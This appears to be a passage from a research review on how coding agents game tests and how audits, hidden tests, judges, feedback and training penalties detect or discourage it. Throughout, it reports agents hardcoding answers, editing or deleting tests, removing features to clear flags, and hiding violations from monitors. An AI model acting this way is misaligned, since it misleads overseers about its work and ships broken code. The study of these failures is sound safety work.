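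In a SWE-bench Pro task for the music server Navidrome, GPT-5.6 Sol's patch overlooked a stated requirement. The server had to record which image files belong to each album, and the task description required a new database column for them. The patch added the field to the program but never created the column. It still passed the only test the benchmark ran, which checked that a scan of a folder finds `cover.jpg`. Yao and colleagues refuted the patch with a test that sets up a temporary database and looks for the column. The project's own database tests would also have caught the mistake, but the benchmark didn't run them.

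All three static checks examine what a patch adds or changes, so they have no line to flag when the defect is a missing file.

In a DeepSWE task, agents added a cookie store to the Python library httpx. Forty-two patches passed, but a cheaper version of the audit refuted 24 of them. Nine of the 24 crashed when a program passed the store to a single request instead of the whole client. Others stored cookies they should have rejected, or lost the Secure attribute, which restricts a cookie to encrypted connections. None of the defects that Yao and colleagues describe for this task involves a copied answer, a changed test or a suppressed exception.

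Some wrong patches leave traces that the checks could find. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding model. A language-model review judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One skips the exact path that the test checks, which the literal-overlap check would flag. Another recognises the test's random seeds and looks up the answers in a table. But the static checks have no rule for two others among the 60, one that drops security checks from an endpoint for access tokens and one that loads only 400 of 589 language definitions for a syntax highlighter.

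### Repairs in the wrong part of the program

An agent can also attempt a genuine fix in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found 55 that no agent solved. For 12 of those, the reference patch changes a single file and at most ten lines.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches for these 12 tasks with the reference patches. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten tasks. The researchers attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about the program's architecture. Typically, the agent changed the code where the symptom appeared, such as a caller, instead of the called function that contained the fault.

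One task concerns matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. When a program saved a figure, matplotlib saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time the program loaded the file, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line reference patch restores the original value before saving. The best agent tried to prevent the doubling itself and edited four files of display code.

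These patches passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's, so they didn't count as repairs. A developer who had only the agents' tests might have accepted them. They resemble the symptom fixes that Wang and colleagues found in C and C++ programs, and a static check would be no better at catching them.

The reference patch may not always be in the right place, though. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from this benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. Tasks that all 19 agents failed are likely candidates for this problem. For django-10999, Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the difference between the agent's patch and the reference patch as one between the issue's fix and a redesign, which suggests that the agent did roughly what the issue proposed.

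### Hidden tests

Hidden tests catch some patches that static checks miss. The length-based formula for `total_minutes` triggers none of the checks, but it returns 65 for "2:10:00" instead of 130, so a hidden test on that input catches it. The patch that strips a trailing ":00" passes the same test.

Gabor and colleagues measured how well hidden tests work in EvilGenie, their benchmark of 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could edit everything in its folder, including the visible test cases and the script that runs them. The researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

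The researchers ran three commercial agents with 2025 models: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then used three methods to detect hacking. The first flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second flagged any solution that edited or deleted the test files. The third used five language models to judge the final code. A person reviewed every flagged solution, and the researchers also spot-checked some unflagged ones.

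Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one, the program must find a pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, any pair whose second number is 1 is valid, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The table gives results for the 145 clear problems, then for the nine ambiguous ones.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
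|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 112 / 2 | 61 / 1 | 85 / 2 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 31 / 2 | 51 / 3 | 54 / 5 |
| Hardcoded test cases | 1 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 / 1 | 30 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Modified test file | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Deleted test file | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

The agents hardcoded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at clear problems (0.9%) and in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones (33%). The nine ambiguous problems are too few for a precise rate, but the large difference suggests that much of the hardcoding in benchmarks could come from tests that a legitimate solution can't pass.

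None of the four hardcoded solutions to clear problems passed all the tests. Two failed a hidden test, and the other two failed even the visible ones because the agent had hardcoded only a few cases. So a static check for hardcoding would not have changed any verdict on those problems. On the ambiguous problems, three of the nine hardcoded solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests.

Hidden tests were less effective against heuristics. Claude Code wrote 30 heuristics for the clear problems. Six passed the visible tests, including the three mentioned earlier that also passed the hidden tests.

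Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hardcoded, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Those four are false alarms if the goal is to detect cheating, but all 14 were correctly marked as failures if the goal is to count correct solutions.

The check for edited test files was much worse at finding wrong solutions. Gemini CLI modified the test script once and deleted it in several other attempts while tidying up. The paper gives the number of deletions as both six and five, but its results table supports five. All of these solutions were correct, so a check that rejected any solution with an edited or deleted test file would have rejected only correct ones.

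Hidden tests take little compute to run, but someone has to write them, and a developer with a new bug usually has no extra tests to hold back. They also have to stay hidden. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* showed attacking models the fail-to-pass tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with the start of each reference patch, and asked for wrong patches that would pass. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs. The study counts a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the reference patch on any of a few trial inputs, which is a strict standard. On 21.8% of the tasks, the difference appeared on an input described in the issue.

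A static check can easily detect several of these deliberate attacks. One changes its behaviour when it finds either of two test functions on the call stack, and another works only for the file names in the test.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

According to Gabor and colleagues, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built the benchmark ImpossibleBench by altering the tests of SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench problems so that they contradict the problem statement or each other. No legitimate solution can pass every test, so an agent that does must have exploited the tests, and nobody has to judge whether its solution is a hack.

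For `total_minutes`, the altered test might require "1:05:00" to give 66 while the issue still specifies 65. An agent that follows the issue fails the test, and can pass only by special-casing the string, changing the test or finding some other trick.

Gabor and colleagues raise two objections to the benchmark. First, many of the violations are corrections to the faulty test, which a developer might well want even though the agents had instructions not to touch the tests. Second, the benchmark counts only agents that pass every test, so it misses failed attempts at cheating, such as Claude Code's partly hardcoded solutions.

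Cheating rates also differ widely between the two benchmarks. On the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. On EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, the rates were 44% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. A cheating rate therefore depends as much on the kind of faulty test as on the model.

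An impossible task has no genuine repair, so any patch that passes one is a known violation. An evaluator could run the static checks on these patches to measure recall without asking anyone to label them, which could help to calibrate a gate. But with no genuine repairs to compare against, impossible tasks can't show whether an ordinary repair is genuine.

### Tests written after the fact

An evaluator can also write new tests after a benchmark, or even a patch, exists. Yu and colleagues strengthen each task's tests once and use the strengthened tests to evaluate every agent. A language model first writes extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, an analysis of the code finds the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and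 the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has reached.

The second stage looks for wrong patches that still pass the tests. A model writes variants of the reference patch with subtle mistakes, and three models vote on whether each variant behaves the same as the reference patch. The system then adds a test to reject any wrong variant that passes and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent variant.

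With only the initial extra tests, SWE-ABS rejected at least one agent's patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Testing the unreached lines raised this to 198, and using the wrong variants raised it to 251. This cost $4.98 for each of those 251 tasks.

The process still produced unfair tests. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 (10.6%) with tests too closely tied to the reference patch. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 19.78%. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

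#### One audit per patch

TESTJACK reads a patch, then writes tests specific to it. An audit agent first prepares three copies of the project, one with the audited patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. A test that passes on the unpatched copy provides no evidence of the repair. The agent then splits the task description into requirements and notes which the existing tests cover.

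Next, it looks for likely defects. It finds branches in the patch that no test executes, applies the detectors for hardcoding and tampering described earlier, and makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether the tests notice. For each suspected defect, it writes a test. The test refutes the patch only if it meets all of these conditions:

```text
the test checks something that the task requires
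and the reference patch passes it
and the audited patch fails it
```

The `total_minutes` example shows why the first two are necessary. A model that misread the issue might write a test that expects "2:10:45" to round up to 131. The reference patch returns 130, so the test fails and the system discards it. Another test might expect "2:15:00:00" to give 135. The reference patch passes this test because it ignores everything after the second part, but the issue doesn't cover strings with four parts, so a repair that raises an error for them is just as valid.

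A second agent enforces the first condition by comparing each test with the task description, without using the reference patch to decide what the task requires. This step has a large effect. Yao and colleagues cite the earlier system PatchDiff, which looks for any behavioural difference between a patch and the reference. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect.

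Requirements that the description only implies are harder to handle. If most of the models with passing patches skip an implied requirement, TESTJACK attributes the omission to the description and doesn't refute the patches for it. For example, one task added a flag to Textual, a library for text-based interfaces, to record whether a log display is following new entries. The description didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The reference patch sets it to false, but all 30 agent patches set it to true, so TESTJACK doesn't refute them for this difference.

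Yao and colleagues point out that this rule excuses wrong patches in two situations. Agents may recognise a requirement but skip it because the tests don't reward it, or they may all misread the task in the same way.

The reference patch also limits what the audit can find. If the developer overlooked a requirement, a correct test for it fails on the reference patch, so the system discards the test. Without a reference patch, as with a newly reported bug, the system can't check the second condition by execution.

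#### The cost of an audit

The researchers estimate that the full audit of the 2,931 passing patches on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon cost about $26,000, or roughly $9 per patch, and a static check costs almost nothing by comparison.

A cheaper version of the audit starts with tests based on the task alone, then audits up to three randomly chosen patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On those three benchmarks, it cost $4,037 and found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had refuted. But the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of the 1,863 patches that the cheaper version refuted.

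Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions. The comparison uses the full audit as ground truth, but that audit can also miss defects. Some of the extra refutations may therefore be right, but an evaluator who relied on the reduced audit alone to accept or reject patches could reject hundreds of correct ones.

When run on the same patches, SWE-ABS rejected 9.9% of those the full audit had refuted. The audit agreed with 50.4% of SWE-ABS's rejections. Whoever writes tests in advance has to anticipate each mistake, and agents make many that nobody anticipates. But an evaluator can reuse the tests for every future tool, so all tools are compared on the same tests.

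### Classifiers trained on code features

A classifier trained on labelled patches, such as the logistic regression in *hacktrace*, takes little compute to run and can detect combinations that no single rule covers, such as a new constant in an unusually short function. But it uses the same code as the static checks, so it can't directly detect that Navidrome's database needed another column. A classifier trained on deliberate hacks may also miss the 82 patches that Yu and colleagues classed as wrong logic or incomplete fixes, because those patches may look like ordinary code.

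### Language-model judges

A language model can process the requirement as well as the code, so it can detect that a duration is unrelated to the length of a string. Gabor and colleagues gave their judges the problem statement and the final solution, but not the tests, and had them classify each solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The table shows the judges' errors on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which human reviewers had labelled as hacks.

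| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On clear problems, most of the judges made one error or none. The sample has only 12 hacks, too few for the table to show which of the better judges is best. The number of misses may also be too low, because people mostly reviewed solutions that some method had flagged. A hack that every method overlooked is counted here as a legitimate solution.

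Both fixes that GPT-5 missed were for a problem with an incorrect test case. The agent added a special case to pass that test. GPT-5 couldn't see the test and may have taken the special case for an honest mistake. A literal overlap check, which compares the code with the tests, might have found the match.

The static check would probably have raised one of the same false alarms as GPT-5. The tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer, following no rule. Claude Code's program calculated the right value, compared it with a list of known answers such as 33.4, and printed it in the matching format. The code contains many constants from the tests, but the human reviewers accepted it because it did solve the problem.

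Contest solutions are easy to judge because they are short and their requirements are precise. Gabor and colleagues report that the judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites another experiment in which a judge identified malicious patches for SWE-bench Verified with 55.4% accuracy.

#### When running the code contradicts the judge

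That study also had a judge read tests that language models had written to block wrong patches and predict whether each test would work. The study then checked the predictions by running each test on the wrong patch and the reference patch. A test counted as working only if the wrong patch failed it and the reference patch passed.

Of the 61 positive verdicts that this procedure could check, 30 were wrong. Many of the tests failed on the reference patch. Discarding those before asking the judge was a first improvement, but 16 of 42 positive verdicts were still wrong. The judge's verdicts implied that seven tasks were fully repaired, but execution confirmed only one. All the execution checks on SWE-bench, including the attacks, used about $14 in model fees and a few hours of computing time.

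Running the code can show that two patches behave differently, but it can't always show which result is acceptable. When the study compared the 873 training patches with their reference patches, 169 gave a different result on an input that the issue describes. A judge, Claude Opus 5.5, read each case and called 60 patches wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless ones differed only in ordering or formatting, and in 15 cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did.

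A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches that the first judge called wrong and flagged 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% counting only patches that both judges called wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person labelled the cases, so the study can't show which figure is more accurate.

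## How repair agents respond when the checks become feedback or reward

So far, this report has covered using the checks to evaluate finished patches. A developer can also use them to change what the agent writes, by putting the rules in its instructions, returning the flags so that it can try again, or lowering its reward during training when a check raises a flag. All three give the agent a reason to avoid flags, but it can do that without fixing the bug.

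For example, if a rule against silent exception handlers flags the exception patch for `total_minutes`, the agent can clear the flag with the genuine repair or with the earlier guard, `if s.count(":") != 1: return 0`, which still gives a wrong answer. The rule accepts both because neither contains a silent exception handler.

### Instructions that forbid superficial fixes

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can include the purpose of a rule as well as the pattern to avoid. But the agent has to judge its own patch, and an instruction can't prevent it from judging badly.

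In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B a review prompt after it submits a patch. The agent must assume that the patch is wrong and look for the reason. It must reject three kinds of symptom fix: swallowing an exception, forcing a value into range, and special-casing the input quoted in the issue. It must also confirm that it hasn't renamed, weakened or deleted an existing test. The agent goes through this review up to three times.

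The agent resolved 184 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the reviews and 189 in a single attempt without them. The reviewed runs took 4.6 times as many steps, and 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no code changes.

This is weak evidence about the ban, because the prompt contains many other instructions and Mohsin and colleagues didn't test the ban separately or count symptom fixes. The ban could also help without raising the score. If a special case for the issue's input already passes the hidden tests, replacing it with a genuine repair doesn't change the number of resolved tasks.

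Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, found larger effects on tasks with faulty tests. The experiment used nine of EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, whose tests can reject a correct solution. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, giving 360 runs per condition.

Before the analysis, Gomez defined reward hacking as hardcoding an answer or modifying the test files. Gomez used GPT-4o to check the final code for hardcoded answers and a script to check whether the agent had changed `test.py` or `test_cases.json`. A run counted as hacking if either method detected it.

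| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to reward-hack | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting a faulty task | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

The policy defines reward hacking as any approach that passes the evaluation without a correct, general solution. It lists forbidden patterns, including weakened assertions, swallowed test failures, hardcoded outputs and changes to the test runner's settings. With the policy alone, hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 12, but edits to the test files fell only from 35 to 23.

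One of the eight models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often when told not to cheat, in 48.9% of runs with the short instruction compared with 24.4% with no instruction. Each model had 45 runs per condition, so one such increase among eight models could be chance.

#### A way to report a faulty task

The reporting tool lets an agent that faces a wrong test describe the problem, list what it tried and recommend what a human reviewer should do. Without the tool, the agent can only fail the test or find a way around it. In the SymPy task described earlier, an agent could use such a tool to report that an existing test still requires the old error, instead of rewriting the test.

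The agents sent 154 reports, and 153 of them correctly identified the fault in the tests. In 152 of the 154 runs with a report, the agent did not also hack. Agents sent reports in 26.4% of runs when they had both the tool and the policy, compared with 16.4% when they had the tool alone. The tool's effect doesn't come only from giving agents another option, because its instructions also told them that reporting is always better than gaming the tests.

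Hacking fell without a clear rise in correct solutions. Separate validators judged 50.6% of solutions correct with nothing extra and 52.5% with the policy and tool, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across the table's conditions, excluding the short instruction, 70 runs counted as hacking because the agent had edited a test file, even though it also submitted a correct solution. A gate that restored the tests could count those solutions as genuine.

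The result also rests on only nine problems. Without any intervention, agents hacked in 77.5% of runs on one problem and 2.5% on another. Gomez continued only with models that hacked in at least 8% of the initial runs and, for most of them, used those same runs as the baseline. Some of the later fall may therefore be a return to the models' usual rates.

### Returning flags for another attempt

When a checker returns its flags, the agent learns which line broke which rule and can edit the patch until no flags remain. This helps most when the agent didn't know the rule. But the agent may treat an empty list of flags as the goal.

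*Fixed or Deleted?* measured both effects with pull requests to ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature, and 25 of them contained a total of 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke a project's rules, for example by importing web code into the data layer or adding a command without its required test. The defects aren't superficial fixes, but the agents' responses to them show what agents do to clear a flag.

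Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times. In one condition, they reviewed the change and fixed any problems without help. In the others, CodeAssure, a commercial checker, gave them the location of each violation and a goal for its repair, and they could make a second attempt if it still flagged violations. CodeAssure ran both with and without a rule that reports when the agent has deleted a file that the pull request added.

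The table shows results for 125 runs per model and condition. A run counts as repaired only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there.

| Model | Outcome | No checker | Checker, deletion rule off | Checker, deletion rule on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Repaired | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| | Feature removed | 13 runs | 19 runs | 7 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Repaired | 46% | 70% | 90% |
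| | Feature removed | 31 runs | 29 runs | 2 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | Repaired | 45% | 85% | 93% |
| | Feature removed | 44 runs | 17 runs | 0 runs |

Feedback greatly increased the number of repairs, but without the deletion rule it barely reduced Sonnet's deletions, and Haiku's deletions increased. In that condition, an evaluator who checked only whether the defect was gone would have credited Sonnet with repairing 97%, when it had repaired 70%.

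Like any rule that looks for a specific pattern, the deletion rule missed changes that had the same effect in another form. It checked for deleted or emptied files, but 8 of the 70 Python repairs made with the rule on kept the file and removed the behaviour that the pull request had added. In those eight, deleting a piece of validation code satisfied a separate rule about which parts of the program could import each other.

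Feedback can also narrow an agent's search. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs with the checker, Haiku fixed only the reported call. Without the checker, it repaired the whole defect every time.

On five correct pull requests, agents without the checker made unnecessary code edits in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in five more. The checker reported no violations, and agents that used it left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. But the agents with the checker were told to fix reported violations, while those without it were told to review the change, so the difference may come from the instructions.

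The author works for the company that makes the checker, and the same team wrote the program that scored the repairs. The agents with and without the checker also had different instructions and numbers of attempts, which affects the comparison between them. The comparison with the deletion rule on and off is easier to interpret because only that rule changed.

#### Free tools on the same defects

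Nine free static-analysis tools, run with standard settings and no project-specific rules, together found 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found six of the ten Rust defects, partly because several of those defects stopped the code from compiling. Semgrep found two defects across all the languages, Pylint and SonarQube found one each, and Ruff found none of the seven Python defects. Some tools found the same defect.

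CodeAssure detected at least part of each of the 31, but it had each project's rules and the free tools didn't, so the result shows the value of having the rules, not that one analyser is better. Checks for superficial fixes also need project-specific information, such as the names of helper functions that suppress exceptions.

#### Feedback from running the patch

Mohsin and colleagues also tested feedback from running the code. The agent writes a test that reproduces the defect, and the system runs it with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, it hasn't exercised the defect, so the patch gets no credit and the search moves to another part of the program.

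This search resolved 264 of the 500 tasks, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts, and used about half as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, it resolved 237. The feedback still depends on the agent's own test, so a patch that suppresses the exception would earn credit if that test checked only for a crash.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward comes only from the tests, training reinforces superficial fixes that pass them. Penalizing attempts that the static checks flag should discourage such fixes, but it also teaches the model to avoid legitimate code that the checks wrongly flag. Superficial fixes that the checks miss still earn the full reward.

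In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tried penalizing its Qwen-Turbo model during training. A monitor scans the log of each attempt, including commands, web requests and edits, and checks mainly for signs that the agent searched for the existing fix. It lowers the reward when it finds a known pattern. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts and adds new patterns for the monitor to detect.

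These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate, the sum of the two rows above it, fell by almost eight percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The fall also suggests that the model gave up some shortcuts, since hiding them would not have lowered its pass rate.

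However, the penalties and the count of unflagged passes both came from the same monitor. A model trained to avoid its flags could score better by solving tasks honestly or by using shortcuts the monitor didn't detect, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two. The result also provides little evidence about hardcoding or exception handlers, because the monitor mostly targeted a different behaviour.

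#### Repairing the tests instead of penalising the model

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* used a detector closer to the static checks. The detector compares syntax trees to find edits to tests and test settings, looks for code that reads stored answers or redefines equality, and reruns each solution in a clean folder. The study trained a small model on 256 Python tasks with exploitable tests, keeping the detector the same but varying the response to a flag.

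The table shows how often the model cheated during training and how it then performed on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open. The last column counts the tasks it solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to a flagged solution | Cheating in training | Cheating on new tasks | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Give it no reward | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
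| Leave that attempt out of training | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Remove the whole task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repair the task's tests | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The last method leaves the flagged solution's reward unchanged but closes the loophole for later attempts. A repair agent can make the tests and their settings read-only, move stored answers where later attempts can't access them, or require the right number of tests to run. A repair takes effect only if the scored assertions are still present and not marked as skipped, the flagged solution now fails, and known good solutions still pass.

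Penalties also stopped nearly all the cheating, but once cheating was rare, nearly all the remaining flags were false alarms. The detector flagged correct programs that were too slow for the clean rerun, so more than ten times as many valid solutions as real cheats lost their reward. A language model that read only the code wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, or about 86 for every cheat it caught.

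The environment repairs also began with false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 448 solutions, but none of these flags changed a test or removed a solution's reward.

Another version of the penalty used a language model that also read the agent's reasoning. This version did not reduce cheating, and it moved violations into less visible forms.

A model can still fit its code to read-only tests. In 32 of the study's tasks, the tests were already read-only but covered only two or three examples. Further isolation repaired none of these tasks, while adding tests for other inputs repaired 30. Cheating during training fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

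Late repairs also failed to remove the habit of cheating. When the researchers introduced them for a model that had already learned to cheat, cheating in training fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on the new tasks with open loopholes.

The rates of cheating don't represent ordinary models, because the researchers first trained this one on 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest solutions. Each method also seems to have had only one training run, so the advantage of repairs over penalties, about eight percentage points, might shrink in a repeat. But the gap between acting on flags and doing nothing is much larger.

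### Training on the gate or keeping it for measurement

Hidden tests and static gates both lose their independence if their results guide the agent. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 passing patches are superficial, and a static gate catches 40 of them. After training with the gate's flags as penalties, the model replaces 20 of those 40 with genuine repairs and the other 20 with superficial fixes that the gate can't detect.

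In a hypothetical example, a model that used to write 50 superficial fixes, 10 of which the gate missed, now writes 30, and the gate misses them all. The model has improved because it writes fewer superficial fixes, but more of them now count as repairs. An evaluator who relied on the gate would conclude that the problem had disappeared. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for the three checks.

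Using the gate only for measurement preserves its value as evidence, but in both training studies, models trained on test results alone, with no penalty or repair, learned to exploit the tests. The best candidates for training are therefore measures that close a loophole without judging a patch's style, such as restoring the original tests and trying more inputs. Neither measure penalizes a genuine repair, as long as the tests are correct.

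Rules about constants and exception handlers carry more risk in training. A false alarm during measurement lowers one score, but repeated ones during training can teach a model not to write useful exception handlers, such as one that keeps a job queue running. A developer who still wants to use these rules could keep the penalty small. Mohsin and colleagues limit the extra terms in their training reward so that together they can never outweigh the reward for a correct patch. With a similar limit on the penalty for static flags, a genuine repair that was flagged would still receive a higher reward than a wrong patch that was not, provided that another method could reliably distinguish them.

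The final measurement needs evidence that didn't guide the training, such as hidden tests on new inputs, a separate set of rules, or human review of a random sample of patches. The sample should include patches that no check flagged, because a model trained against the checks would have its remaining superficial fixes there.
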